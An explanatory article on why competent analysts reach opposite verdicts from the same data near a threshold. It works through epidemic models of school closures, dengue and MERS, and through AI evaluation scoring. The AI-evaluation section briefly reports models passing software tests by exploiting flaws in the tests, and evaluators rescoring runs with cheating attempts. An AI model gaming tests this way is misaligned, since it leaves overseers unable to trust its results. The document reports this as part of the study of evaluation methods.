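# Opposite conclusions from the same data: thresholds, noisy estimates and disputed AI evaluations

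## What does it mean for the same data to support opposite conclusions?

Researchers often use measurements to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether an epidemic is growing or whether an AI system is safe enough to release. Two competent teams can start with the same measurements and reach opposite answers. Sometimes one team has made a mistake, but not always. Analysts must make many choices that the data do not determine, and when the result is close to the threshold between yes and no, a single defensible choice can reverse the answer.

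In a well-known case, 29 teams of researchers analysed the same football dataset to find out whether referees give red cards to dark-skinned players at higher rates. According to *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026), 20 teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not.

In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and colleagues (2026) tried to find out how common such splits are. They took one claim from each of 100 published studies and gave the original data to at least five independent analysts per claim. Of the 504 reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or nothing conclusive, and 2% found an effect in the opposite direction. All the analysts assigned to a claim agreed with the original study for only 34 of the 100 claims. These figures are rough because the analysts had the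 published papers, which may have led some towards the published answer and others to look for a different one.

Analysts using the same data rarely found effects in opposite directions. Far more often, one analyst found an effect and another could not show one. These two findings are opposite only as answers to the yes-or-no question of whether there is evidence of an effect.

### From records to a verdict

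An analyst starts with raw records, such as case reports or logs of what an AI system did during a test, cleans them, and fits a model to them. A model here is a set of equations with adjustable quantities called parameters, not an AI system. Fitting it means choosing parameter values that bring its output close to the records. The fitted model gives an estimate, which is a number with a margin of error. The analyst then compares the estimate with a threshold or a competing estimate and reaches a verdict, which is a yes-or-no, better-or-worse or act-or-wait conclusion.

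Analysts' choices at every stage of a study can lead to different conclusions. Aczel and colleagues list ambiguous research questions, different measures of the same concept, different ways to prepare the data and different statistical methods, as well as unnoticed errors.

Two analysts can draw opposite conclusions from the same data even when their estimates are close. Suppose a health office records 500 new cases of a disease in one week and 510 in the next, and people who catch the disease pass it on about a week later. One analyst divides 510 by 500 and estimates that each case leads to 1.02 new ones. A second analyst decides that 20 of the second week's reports are duplicates, removes them, and divides 490 by 500 to get 0.98. The two estimates differ by about 4%. But an epidemic grows if each case leads to more than one new case and shrinks if it leads to fewer, so the first analyst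 concludes that the epidemic is growing and the second that it is shrinking.

Neither analyst has good grounds for confidence. Chance alone would move a weekly count of 500 by about 20 in either direction, enough to move either estimate across the threshold. An analyst who reported "somewhere between 0.9 and 1.15" would have described the evidence better but reached no verdict. The distance between two estimates also matters less than where the threshold lies. Estimates of 1.5 and 3 differ by a factor of two, but both mean growth.

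### Thresholds and phases

The value 1 in this example is a threshold, meaning a value at which a system's behaviour, or the verdict on it, changes. A phase is the range on one side of a threshold within which a system behaves in one characteristic way. A system is subcritical below the threshold and supercritical above it. These terms come from physics, where freezing water is said to change phase.

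Epidemiologists usually introduce the threshold through the SIR model, which Kermack and McKendrick published in 1927. It sorts a population into people who are susceptible to a disease, people who are infected, and people who have recovered and are now immune. The model makes strong simplifying assumptions. Nobody enters or leaves the population, everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, and immunity lasts. Two parameters then govern the epidemic. The transmission rate, β, is the number of people whom one infected person would infect per day if everyone else were susceptible. The recovery rate, γ, determines how long an infection lasts, on average 1/γ days. As Eshtewy, Forootani and Ahangari Sisi (2026), in *Survey on mathematical modeling of infectious disease dynamics*, set out, these combine into a single number:

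*R* = (*S* / *N*) × (*β* / *γ*)

Here *S* is the number of susceptible people and *N* is the whole population. *R* is the reproduction number, the average number of people whom one infected person infects. β/γ is the value of *R* when nobody is immune, and *S*/*N* scales it down as immunity spreads. If *R* starts above 1, infections rise to a peak, then fall as susceptible people become scarce; otherwise they fall from the beginning. With β at 0.3 and γ at 0.1, for example, an infection lasts ten days and *R* starts at 3, so the epidemic stops growing once only a third of the population remains susceptible.

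The line at *R* = 1 is a dynamical threshold, meaning that it is part of the system itself and crossing it changes what happens next. If we project the health office's two estimates forward 50 weeks, ignoring the build-up of immunity, 500 cases a week become about 1,350 at 1.02 new infections per case and about 180 at 0.98. The records could hardly separate the two estimates in the second week, yet the forecasts end up more than sevenfold apart. If nobody intervenes, the course of the epidemic will eventually show which estimate was closer. Gandolfi, Aspri and colleagues (2022), in *A new threshold reveals the uncertainty about the effect of school opening*, argue that a dynamical threshold explains why studies of school closures during the Covid-19 pandemic disagreed.

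A decision threshold is a line that people draw, such as a pass mark. Crossing it changes the label or the action taken but not the system. For example, researchers commonly call an effect statistically significant if results at least as strong would occur less than 5% of the time when no effect exists. A team that calculates 4% and a team that calculates 6% have nearly the same evidence but report different findings. This kind of threshold divided the 29 teams in the football study into 20 that reported a significant effect and nine that did not. AI developers also set thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, includes a "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, and METR (2026), which tests advanced AI systems, judged that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet it.

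The course of an epidemic can settle a dispute about whether it was growing, but later events may never settle a dispute about a decision threshold. An AI model that scores 49% against a pass mark of 50% is much the same as one that scores 51%, and moving the mark to 45% would not change that. The consequences may still be large, since one model goes on sale and the other does not. The two kinds of threshold can also interact. A government that closes schools once weekly cases pass a set number is applying a decision threshold, and the closure may then push *R* below the dynamical threshold.

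### How an AI evaluation produces a number

In an AI evaluation, evaluators give an AI system tasks and grade what it does. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces draft guidance from the US standards agency, divides evaluation into defining the objectives and selecting the tests, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The objectives matter because the same system can be good enough for one purpose but not for another.

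The systems in question are mostly language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. A language model by itself only produces text. To let it write and run programs or search for files, evaluators place it inside a scaffold, software that gives it tools, instructions and repeated turns during a test. The AI developer Anthropic notes in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that a test of such an agent measures the scaffold and the model working together. A low score may therefore reflect a poor scaffold. Evaluators also set a token budget, a limit on how many tokens (words and fragments of words) the model may process and produce in one attempt. A model that exhausts its budget can fail a task that it would have finished with a larger one.

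Language models do not behave identically each time, so evaluators repeat the tasks. For *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a regularly updated set of measurements, METR runs a model six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software, for a total of roughly 1,000 runs. Before that, it tries out the model on a separate, smaller set of tasks and chooses a suitable scaffold.

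The scoring rule, which comes next, turns what a model did on a task into a success, a failure or a number. Scoring can require judgment even for software, where one can check whether a program works, because a model sometimes passes the check by exploiting a flaw in the test. Somebody must then decide how to score the run. METR searches for suspicious runs both automatically and by hand, and several human reviewers decide whether to change the scores. A scoring rule can also mark a useful solution as a failure. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and failed the test as written, although its solution was better for the customer.

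The evaluators then combine the scores into one number. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time a skilled human needs for the task, then finds the task length at which the model would succeed half the time. Many evaluations use simpler methods, but these also require a choice. If a model has a 75% chance of success on every attempt at every task, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is about 98%, and the chance that all three succeed is about 42%. Anthropic considers both measures useful. The first suits a tool that only needs to produce one working answer, while the second suits a service that customers rely on to work every time. If a buyer set a pass mark of 90% without saying which measure it applied to, the same runs would pass on the first measure and fail on the second.

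The last step is to compare the number with a fixed threshold or a rival's score. Comparing it with a rival's score is less secure because that score also has a margin of error. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) audited a single AI evaluation, resampling the data and varying the analysis to test how stable its ranking of models was. The full ranking was not stable, and one model moved from sixth place to fourth.

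### Three senses of "same data"

Two parties who disagree about "the same data" may be in quite different situations. In the plainest of these, they analyse the same recorded runs, or the same case counts, in two ways. The records are fixed and only the analysis differs. The football teams were in this situation. So was METR with GPT-5.6 Sol, where one set of runs gave three very different estimates depending on how the evaluators scored attempts to cheat. *The TELOS Collaboration Approach to Reproducibility and Open Science* (2025), which takes its definitions from a project called the Turing Way, uses the word "robust" for a result that survives this treatment: another researcher analyses the same data differently and comes to the same conclusion. (If the researcher repeats the original analysis as well, the results should simply match, and the term is "reproducible".)

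People also speak of the same data when two teams test the same system but each collects its own runs. The Turing Way calls a finding "replicable" if it survives a new dataset and an unchanged analysis. Here chance alone can produce a disagreement, even if both teams use the same analysis. It is also not always clear that the system is the same. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), warns that a model's outputs vary even when evaluators turn its randomness setting to zero. It adds that different companies may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities.

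The loosest use of the phrase covers separate studies that share only a question. One study might examine school closures in one city in spring, and another might examine them elsewhere in autumn, after a new variant of the virus has arrived. Two institutes might each ask how far an AI model trails its best competitors but test it on different tasks. *Open-source Software and Pipelines for Generalizable and Reproducible EEG Analysis* (2026), an overview of methods for analysing recordings of brain activity, calls a finding "generalizable" if it holds when both the data and the analysis change. Many true findings do not generalise. Closing schools may have helped in the first city and done little in the second, and the two studies would then disagree only if their conclusions were reported without the place and date.

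In the strict sense, the same data support opposite conclusions only when analysts reach them from the same records. Sampling luck cannot explain that disagreement, because both analysts used the same sample. The cause must be their choices or errors, and in principle one can find it by changing one choice at a time until the conclusion flips. When the runs or studies differ, the difference in data may be enough to explain the opposite conclusions, and anyone who blames a threshold has to rule that out first.

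## How can two epidemic models fit the same case counts and disagree about closing schools?

When Alberto Gandolfi and four co-authors fitted epidemic models to Covid-19 data, they went back and forth between "making the schools the culprits of the pandemic, or completely absolving them". Their preprint, *The effect of opening schools on the course of Covid-19* (2021), and their 2022 paper attribute this to a dynamical threshold other than *R* = 1. Transmission inside schools drives the outbreak above this threshold but has little effect below it. Two models on opposite sides of the threshold can produce similar total case counts and still lead to opposite advice about closing schools.

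The mathematics is sound, but the threshold is less sharp than the word suggests, and Gandolfi and colleagues' example of it contains two errors.

### A population in two groups

The basic SIR model treats everyone alike, so it cannot represent a measure that affects only pupils. Gandolfi and colleagues therefore divide the population into pupils (group 1) and everyone else, including teachers (group 2). Infection can now pass in four ways, each with its own transmission rate. β11 governs infection among pupils and β22 infection among everyone else. β12 governs infection passing from the rest of the population to pupils, and β21 governs the reverse. The numbers of infected people in the two groups, *I*1 and *I*2, then change at these rates:

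d*I*1/d*t* = β11·*S*1·*I*1 + β12·*S*1·*I*2 − *I*1

d*I*2/d*t* = β21·*S*2·*I*1 + β22·*S*2·*I*2 − *I*2

*S*1 and *S*2 are the numbers of susceptible people in each group, as fractions of the whole population. In each line, the first two terms are new infections and the last is recoveries. Time is measured in units of the average length of an infection, about ten days, so the recovery rate γ equals 1 and does not appear.

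In these models, closing schools means setting β11 to zero, which probably overstates what a closure can do. Rypdal, Rypdal and colleagues cite evidence that many children keep meeting one another after an unplanned closure (*Modelling suggests limited change in the reproduction number from reopening Norwegian kindergartens*, 2021).

The equations are awkward to solve because *S*1 and *S*2 fall as people catch the disease. Early in an outbreak they barely change, so Gandolfi and colleagues hold them at their starting values, *S*1(0) and *S*2(0). This linear approximation works well while few people are infected, and Gandolfi and colleagues put the peak of active cases (people infected at a given moment) at around 1% of the population, on average, in the most exposed countries.

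With *S*1 and *S*2 fixed, four numbers describe the whole outbreak. Together they form the reproduction matrix, in which each entry is the average number of people whom one infected person infects in a given group:

| | By one infected pupil | By one infected person outside the school group |
|---|---|---|
| New infections among pupils | β11·*S*1(0) | β12·*S*1(0) |
| New infections among everyone else | β21·*S*2(0) | β22·*S*2(0) |

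In the paper's main example, pupils make up a fifth of the population, so *S*1(0) is 0.2 and *S*2(0) is about 0.8. Both cross rates, β12 and β21, are 0.5, and β22 is 2, so an infected adult infects 1.6 people outside the school group and 0.1 pupils, while an infected pupil infects 0.4 people outside it. A β11 of 10 means that each infected pupil infects two other pupils, because pupils are only a fifth of the population.

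### Why transmission in schools can hardly matter

Suppose for a moment that the two groups never meet. There are then two separate epidemics. Outside schools, each round of infection multiplies cases by 1.6, so ten rounds multiply them about 110 times. If each infected pupil infects 1.2 others, cases among pupils grow only sixfold over the same ten rounds, and the total barely depends on them. If each infected pupil infects two others, cases among pupils grow a thousandfold and swamp everything else. In the long run the faster group determines the total, and the threshold lies where the two groups are equally fast:

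β11\* = β22·*S*2(0) / *S*1(0)

In the main example this is 2 × 0.8 / 0.2, or 8.

Real groups do infect each other. After several rounds of infection the cases settle into a fixed mix of pupils and others, and from then on both groups grow at the same rate. The factor by which this mix grows in each round is the larger eigenvalue of the reproduction matrix. As *Modeling complex systems* (2021) sets out, this eigenvalue is the reproduction number of the whole population, and the growth rate of the outbreak is γ(*R* − 1), here simply *R* − 1. If *a*11 and *a*22 stand for the diagonal entries of the matrix and *a*12 and *a*21 for the other two, then

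*R* = ½ [ *a*11 + *a*22 + √( (*a*11 − *a*22)² + 4·*a*12·*a*21 ) ]

The cross terms are small, so the square root is roughly the gap between *a*11 and *a*22. Extra transmission in schools raises the sum *a*11 + *a*22. If schools are the slower group, it also narrows the gap by almost as much, so the two changes nearly cancel and *R* barely rises. If schools are the faster group, it widens the gap, and *R* rises almost one for one with *a*11. In the main example, raising β11 from 0 to 8 lifts *R* only from 1.62 to 1.80, while raising it from 8 to 16 lifts *R* to 3.22.

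Cross-infection also makes the threshold less sharp. Gandolfi and colleagues place a band around it with a half-width of 2√(β12·β21·*S*2(0)/*S*1(0)). In the main example, the band runs from 6 to 10. They calculate that open schools would add at most 30% to total infections over the first 50 days if β11 is below 6.344. Repeating their calculation gives the same bound.

The next table applies the same method to a range of values. It assumes, as they do, that the first infections are all outside schools, and compares keeping schools open for 50 days with keeping them closed throughout.

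| β11 | *R* with schools open | Cut in active cases on day 50 from closing schools |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.65 | 12% |
| 6 | 1.68 | 24% |
| 8 (threshold) | 1.80 | 44% |
| 10 | 2.08 | 71% |
| 12 | 2.45 | 90% |

There is no jump at 8, and over 50 days an error of a few percent in β11 moves the forecast by a few percentage points. The contrast would sharpen over a longer period because differences in growth compound. As Gandolfi and colleagues suggest, "tiny changes in the calibration" can send a model to one side or the other, but in this model a tiny change does not by itself turn a useless closure into a decisive one. That takes a large change in the parameters, and the dispute arises only if that change leaves the total case count nearly the same.

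The last row of the table uses a reference value from Gandolfi and colleagues, who take β11 to be about six times β22, based on a survey of social contacts before the pandemic. This gives 12 when β22 is 2. They comment that transmission in schools is almost irrelevant at these values, but their own formula implies the opposite. The threshold for this population is four times β22, so schools with ordinary contacts are above it, and closing them would lower *R* by about a third.

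The threshold also changes with circumstances. During a lockdown, each infected person outside schools infects fewer than one other person, and the epidemic dies out unless schools sustain it. Gandolfi and colleagues calculate a lockdown threshold of about 4.76, with β22 at 1 and the cross rates at 0.25. At this value of β11, *R* for the whole population equals 1, which is the usual epidemic threshold. If a campaign vaccinates adults but not pupils, the threshold is about 5.03, where each infected pupil infects exactly one other pupil. The same school, with a β11 of 6, would therefore be subcritical in the initial outbreak and supercritical in the lockdown.

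A small effect on *R* can therefore have a large effect on the epidemic. Rypdal and colleagues simulated individual households and schools in two Norwegian cities in the spring of 2020, when the country had suppressed its first wave. They found that reopening kindergartens and the lowest school grades would raise *R* by about 0.10 in Oslo and 0.14 in Tromsø if the virus spread in schools as readily as pandemic influenza. In three of the four Oslo simulations they show, reopening made little difference because *R* stayed below 1. In the other, reopening pushed *R* above 1 and set off a second wave.

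### One case curve, two explanations

To show how the threshold could mislead an analyst, Gandolfi and colleagues generated artificial case counts from two sets of parameters, both with the population and cross rates of the main example. In the first, which we can call the school-driven scenario, β11 is 10 and β22 is 2. The threshold is 8, so the schools are supercritical. In the second, the community-driven scenario, β11 is 6 and β22 is 2.57, which puts β11 well below the threshold of 10.28.

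The figures below are calculated from these parameters with the linear approximation and do not appear in the paper. Growth rates are per ten days and apply once the mix of cases has stabilized.

| | School-driven | Community-driven |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate, schools open | 1.08 | 1.10 |
| Growth rate, schools closed | 0.62 | 1.08 |
| Doubling time, schools open | 6.4 days | 6.3 days |
| Doubling time, schools closed | 11.1 days | 6.4 days |
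| Cut in active cases on day 50 from closing schools | 71% | 13% |

With schools open, the two outbreaks eventually grow at almost the same rate. An analyst who believed the school-driven model would recommend closing schools, because closure nearly doubles the time cases take to double. In the community-driven model, closure barely slows the outbreak.

β11 is 40% lower and β22 is 29% higher in the community-driven scenario than in the school-driven one. In the school-driven scenario, an infected pupil infects 2.0 other pupils and an infected adult infects 1.6 other people outside the school group. In the community-driven scenario, these figures are 1.2 and about 2.06. Infection spreads faster among pupils in the first scenario and faster outside the school group in the second, but the faster group's speed is nearly the same in both. The total case count depends almost entirely on that speed.

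A steadily growing total gives very little information for choosing between the two models. It has a size and a growth rate, and many combinations of four transmission rates produce the same pair. According to *Modeling complex systems*, a model with only one group can always match the reproduction number and early growth of a model with several. We therefore can't tell from the total that there are two groups, let alone which one leads. Statisticians treat this as a problem of identifiability.

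Rypdal and colleagues had the same difficulty with a far more detailed model. They hoped to infer the rate of transmission inside schools from Norway's *R* after schools reopened, but concluded that they could not. In their Oslo simulations, raising in-school transmission from zero to the level of pandemic influenza added only 0.10 to *R*, so an error of 0.05 in *R* would put the inferred in-school rate off by half the influenza level. The Norwegian Institute of Public Health's estimate of *R* shortly before reopening was 0.70, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 1.

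### Two errors in the published example

Gandolfi and colleagues write that an analyst would find closure "basically useless" in their first scenario and would draw the opposite conclusion in their second. This reverses the two scenarios. The first is the school-driven one, where they correctly describe in-school transmission as supercritical a few lines earlier, and by their own parameters closing schools removes most of the cases. Somebody probably swapped the labels, since the caption of the accompanying figure mentions the subcritical scenario first. The error doesn't affect the paper's argument.

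The other error is the claim that the two case curves are "basically indistinguishable". Gandolfi and colleagues start the school-driven outbreak with 30 infected people per million and the community-driven one with 5.5 per million. In the caption they call these numbers slightly different, though one is more than five times the other. By day 50 the linear approximation gives about 2,450 active cases per million in the school-driven scenario and 1,430 in the community-driven one, a ratio of 1.7. They added random noise to the curves without stating how much, but ordinary day-to-day noise would not hide a gap that large lasting for weeks.

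If the community-driven outbreak starts with 9.4 infected people per million, the curves meet on day 50. They differ threefold at the start and by about 28% on day 30, but are within about 10% of each other from day 40 to day 60. The early gap may not help an analyst much, because Gandolfi and colleagues consider the initial number of infections almost impossible to estimate when nobody is yet looking for the disease.

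This repair is imperfect because the school-driven outbreak starts slowly. Its first cases are all outside schools, and the infection takes time to reach the group in which it spreads faster. Between day 30 and day 50, cases grow about sevenfold in the school-driven outbreak and ninefold in the community-driven one, a difference that good data could reveal.

A better comparison begins later, once the share of pupils among the cases has settled in each outbreak. If both outbreaks have the same number of active cases at that point, one grows about 225-fold over the next 50 days and the other about 245-fold, so the totals differ by only 9%. Closing schools at the start of those 50 days would have cut the final number by about 94% in the school-driven outbreak and 16% in the community-driven one. The central claim of Gandolfi and colleagues is therefore sound, and this later starting point supports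 it more strongly than their own example does.

### What separate counts for pupils reveal

The two scenarios have similar case totals but different shares of pupils. By day 50, pupils account for about 46% of active cases in the school-driven outbreak and 10% in the community-driven one. In a city of a million people, with the corrected starting number, both models give about 2,450 active cases on that day. These include 1,120 pupils and 1,330 others in the school-driven model, and 240 pupils and 2,200 others in the community-driven model. A random sample of a hundred cases would be enough to tell the two outbreaks apart at that point. The difference takes a few weeks to emerge. The pupils' shares are 11% and 6% on day 10, and 22% and 9% on day 20.

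The speed at which cases rise among pupils is much less useful. *Synchronization in epidemic growth and the impossibility of selective containment* models high-risk and low-risk groups and describes how infections in one group come to follow those in the other, at a lower level and with a short delay. The same happens in the community-driven scenario, where cases among pupils double every 6.3 days, as they do among everyone else. Without infections from outside, cases in those schools would double about every 35 days. Cases can therefore rise steeply among pupils even when schools contribute almost nothing to the outbreak.

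In the model, schools are the faster group if pupils' settled share of active cases is above a threshold. At that threshold, the settled ratio of infected pupils to other infected people is √(*a*12/*a*21). If the two cross rates are equal, as in this example, the ratio is √(0.2/0.8), or one half, so pupils make up a third of active cases. As long as the cross rates are equal, the threshold is the same however much the groups infect each other, which helps because that is hard to measure. If β12 were half of β21, the threshold would fall from 33% to about 26%.

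Separate counts can still mislead if testing misses more infections in one group than in the other. Rypdal and colleagues note that children aged one to nine made up only 1% of confirmed cases in the early outbreak in China. If children were catching the virus as often as adults, testing must have found only about a tenth of their infections. If tests in the school-driven scenario likewise detected every infected adult but only one infected pupil in ten, pupils would appear to make up 8% of cases on day 50. An analyst would conclude that the outbreak was community-driven and advise against closing schools, even though closing them would have worked.

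Testing pupils whether or not they have symptoms largely avoids this. Perez-Saez, Bellon and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving infectious disease dynamics shape school-based intervention effectiveness*, followed 336 young children and 51 staff in Geneva in 2021 and 2022. Whenever a case appeared, they offered swabs and antibody tests to the children and staff in the affected classes, and compared the viruses' genetic sequences to help judge which infections came from outside. They estimated that a child's weekly chance of catching the virus in the community rose from under 0.1% while the Alpha variant dominated to about 16% under Omicron. The chance of catching it from any one infectious classmate stayed near 5%. In simulations of Omicron-like conditions, closing schools prevented a median of 9.5% of pupils' infections.

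That agrees in direction with Gandolfi and colleagues' formula, in which more transmission outside schools raises the threshold and reduces what closing schools can achieve. But Perez-Saez and colleagues calculated the effect of closure on infections among pupils, not on the epidemic in the city as a whole, so their result does not test the threshold itself.

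## When can data not show which side of a threshold a system is on?

Case totals could not separate the school-driven outbreak from the community-driven one because very different parameter values produced nearly the same curve. Statisticians distinguish two forms of this problem. A parameter is structurally identifiable if perfect data, with no errors or gaps, would fit only one value. It is practically identifiable if the noisy, limited data available narrow its value to a useful range. A parameter can be structurally identifiable without being practically identifiable. Kao and Eisenberg (2018), in *Practical unidentifiability of a simple vector-borne disease model*, point out that when parameters cannot be determined separately, some combination of them, such as their product, usually can be.

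The SIR model has a combination of this kind. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at the rate β − γ. Suppose they grow at 5% a day. If an infection lasts five days, γ is 0.2, β must be 0.25, and *R* is 1.25. If it lasts 20 days, γ is 0.05, β must be 0.1, and *R* is 2. Both pairs of values give the same early case counts. If we plot how well each pair fits, the best pairs form what modellers call a ridge. We can't tell from early case counts alone where on the ridge the true values are, but we can tell that *R* is above 1, because β is larger than γ everywhere on the ridge.

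The school threshold is different because the ridge crosses it. In the two-group model, an infected pupil infects *a*11 other pupils and an infected adult infects *a*22 other adults, and swapping these two numbers doesn't change *R*. With the cross-infection of the earlier example, *R* is 2.08 whether *a*11 is 2.0 and *a*22 is 1.6 or the reverse. A continuous curve of values that fit the data equally well joins the two pairs, and schools are the faster group on one half of it and the slower group on the other.

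### How to find a ridge

Analysts usually check identifiability with the profile likelihood. The likelihood of a set of parameter values is the probability of the observed data under the model if those values are correct. To profile one parameter, the analyst fixes it at some value, adjusts all the others to get the best fit, and records the likelihood, then repeats this for many values to produce a curve. If the parameter is identifiable, the fit gets clearly worse on both sides of the best value. On a ridge, the fit barely changes because the other parameters compensate. According to *Efficient data collection for establishing practical identifiability via active learning*, a profile that is flat on even one side of the estimate indicates a problem with practical identifiability.

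How flat is too flat is partly a matter of judgment. Analysts commonly reject any value whose fit is worse than a cut-off corresponding to 95% confidence. Karami, Smirnova and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models*, propose scoring the resulting intervals on a common scale, the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of the upper limit to the lower. A score of 1 means that the limits differ tenfold. In their simulations, longer records generally lowered the score, and measuring more quantities lowered it substantially for some parameters.

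Even a low score can leave it unclear which side of the threshold a system is on. An estimate of *R* between 0.95 and 1.05, for example, scores only about 0.04. *Stochasticity and Practical Identifiability in Epidemic Models* (2025) also warns that a profile of one parameter can miss problems that arise from interactions between parameters. Recording how the other parameters change as the analyst varies the fixed one can help reveal these problems.

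Kao and Eisenberg did this for a 2010 outbreak of dengue, a mosquito-borne disease, in Kaohsiung, Taiwan. They fitted a model of people and mosquitoes to weekly case counts and estimated six parameters. The model was structurally identifiable, but all six profiles were almost flat, even when noise-free simulated counts replaced the real ones. The rate at which mosquitoes infected people and the rate at which people infected mosquitoes could both change greatly while the fit and *R* hardly changed, provided that the product of the two rates stayed about the same.

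Kao and Eisenberg then took two sets of parameters that fitted about equally well, with *R* at 1.30 and 1.33, and simulated a campaign that removed 10% of immature mosquitoes every day. The epidemic barely shrank with their original fit but died out early with the alternative. In the original fit, immature mosquitoes die or mature at a rate of 4.18 per day, so removing another 0.1 per day makes little difference. In the alternative, the rate is only 0.15 per day. The model's equations imply that the campaign would eventually reduce the adult mosquito population by about 5% in the original fit, which would leave *R* above 1, and by about 60% in the alternative, which would push *R* below 1.

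The case counts could thus show that *R* was above 1, but not whether it would stay there after the campaign. Simulated mosquito counts hardly helped. The full model became identifiable only when Kao and Eisenberg fixed at least four of the six parameters, which in practice would mean measuring them in the laboratory or field.

### When perfect case counts are not enough

Some ridges are structural, so more data of the same kind will not help. Muslim (2026), in *Exact moment equivalence and structural nonidentifiability in nonlinear epidemics*, models a disease that spreads in temporary groups of varying size, where a person's risk rises with the square of the number of infected people in the group. In the simplest version of the model, group sizes affect the total number of infections only through their mean and variance. For example, in one population, half of the groups that a person joins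 could have three members and half could have nine. In another, 10% could have two members, about 71% five and about 19% twelve. Both distributions have a mean of 6 and a variance of 9. Muslim proves that every possible course of the epidemic, measured by total infections, has the same probability in both populations.

The two populations can have different outcomes if the mechanism of transmission changes. Muslim adds a weak extra risk that arises only when at least three members of a group are infected. For a disease that leaves no immunity, and with *R* at 0.48 in both populations, there is a range of strengths for this extra risk at which the infection must die out in the three-and-nine population but can persist in the other if enough people have it at the start. It can persist with *R* below 1 because several infected people together pose more than the sum of their separate risks, while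 *R* describes only what happens when infections are rare. The difference is sharp only in an infinitely large population. In Muslim's calculation for 500 people, infections declined in both populations, and the two averages never differed by more than about 8% of the population.

Hébert-Dufresne, Simon and Kiss (2026), in *Fast-variable reduction to complex contagion unifies epidemic models*, find a less absolute limit that applies to a wider range of models. In one, infected people in groups of three reinforce each other's effect. In another, people change their contacts as the disease spreads, and in a third, two diseases help each other. The local details settle much faster than the epidemic develops, and each of these models then reduces to a single equation for the infected share of the population, *i*:

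d*i*/d*t* = *i* × [β_eff(*i*) − γ]

β_eff(*i*) is the effective transmission rate, which may change as the disease becomes more common. Close to the epidemic threshold, when *i* is small, only its starting value and its slope matter. If β_eff falls as *i* rises, infections increase gradually once transmission passes the threshold. If it rises, they can jump to a high level. Different mechanisms can give the same slope, so observations made only near the threshold cannot tell them apart. Observations further away may do so, because the complete curves of β_eff differ.

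This matters because policies act on mechanisms. Two models may give the same growth rate for an epidemic today but predict different effects if people stop meeting in groups. In the school and dengue examples too, the decision depends on how the system would behave after a change, but the data describe the system as it is.

### Is *R* above 1?

Rising or falling case counts usually show whether *R* is above 1, but this takes a lot of data when *R* is close to 1. Sornette (2026), in *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes*, calculates how much for a class of models in which each event can trigger others, which researchers use for earthquakes and financial trading as well as epidemics. The branching ratio, *n*, is the average number of events that one event directly triggers, so in an epidemic it corresponds to *R*. If *n* is 1.2, an analyst needs about 150 cases whose onward infections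 can be observed to have an even chance of detecting that *n* is above 1. If *n* is 1.05, the analyst needs about 2,000. The number of cases needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the distance between *n* and 1. Failing to detect growth in a small outbreak is therefore poor evidence that the outbreak is shrinking.

These models have the same kind of ridge as the SIR model. The growth rate is *n* − 1 divided by the typical delay between an event and those it triggers. A short record gives this rate, but not *n* and the delay separately. In one of Sornette's simulated records, the true delay was 1 and *n* was about 1.28 during a burst of activity. The fit returned a delay of 2.6 and an *n* of 1.71. Both estimates were badly wrong, but together they implied the correct growth rate, about 0.28, and so put *n* on the correct side of 1.

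An assumption built into the model can also move the estimate up to or across the threshold. Outside epidemiology, analysts usually assume that *n* is constant and below 1. Sornette simulated records in which *n* was 0.65 except during one burst, when it was 1.35, and fitted them with a constant *n*. The median estimate was 0.96, and in 86% of the records a statistical test could not rule out a value of 1 or more. An analyst would conclude that the system was close to its critical point, when it had always been either well below or well above it. Sornette calls this apparent criticality and suggests that it may explain some reports of near-critical financial markets, although the simulations show only that this is possible.

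In a real outbreak, the same assumption put the estimate on the wrong side. Sornette analysed 135 cases from the 2015 outbreak of MERS, a respiratory disease, in South Korean hospitals. A constant *n* came out at 1.77, which implies that the outbreak was still expanding in mid-June. When Sornette allowed *n* to change twice, the fit improved greatly and the picture reversed:

| When the infecting patient fell ill | Estimated average number infected |
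|---|---|
| 11 May (the first patient) | 27.5 |
| 17 to 27 May | 3.9 |
| From 28 May | 0.05 |

The ridge would normally make the sizes of these numbers unreliable. But an independent study had already estimated that symptoms began an average of 12.6 days later in the people a patient infected than in the patient, and fixing the time scale at this value removed the ridge. Contact tracers had attributed 26 infections to the first patient, close to the model's 27.5. The result still depends on the time scale. With the 14.5-day average that Sornette calculated from documented pairs of patients, the middle estimate rises to 5.0 and the final change moves from 28 to 25 May. The last figure in the table is probably too low, but contact tracing also suggests a value far below 1.

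It is easier to establish that a system has crossed a threshold than to establish when it crossed. New MERS cases did not peak until 1 June, because people infected earlier were still falling ill. The version of *R* that health agencies usually monitor compares today's new cases with the earlier cases that could have caused them, and it fell below 1 only on 13 June. An official who relied on it might have credited measures from early June with a change that happened in late May. Sornette's method was only two or three days ahead in real time, because nobody can know how many people a patient has infected until those people fall ill.

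Reporting adds a further delay. *Estimation and worldwide monitoring of the effective reproductive number of SARS-CoV-2* compared several published estimates of *R* for Covid-19 and found that Austria's official series appeared shifted in time, because the agency calculated it directly from reported cases. The official margins of error in Austria and Germany were also probably too narrow. Two agencies could therefore both be confident in their estimates and still disagree for a week or more about whether *R* was above 1.

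### Forecasting a crossing

Predicting whether *R* will fall below 1 is harder than seeing whether it already has. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, modelled Spain's first Covid-19 lockdown by letting susceptible people enter confinement at a rate *q* and leave it at a rate *p*. *R* then falls gradually from its initial value, *R*0, towards *R*0 × *p*/(*p* + *q*). The lockdown stops the epidemic if this final value is below 1, and otherwise only slows it. The case curve bends downwards either way, so a slowdown alone does not show that the epidemic is coming under control.

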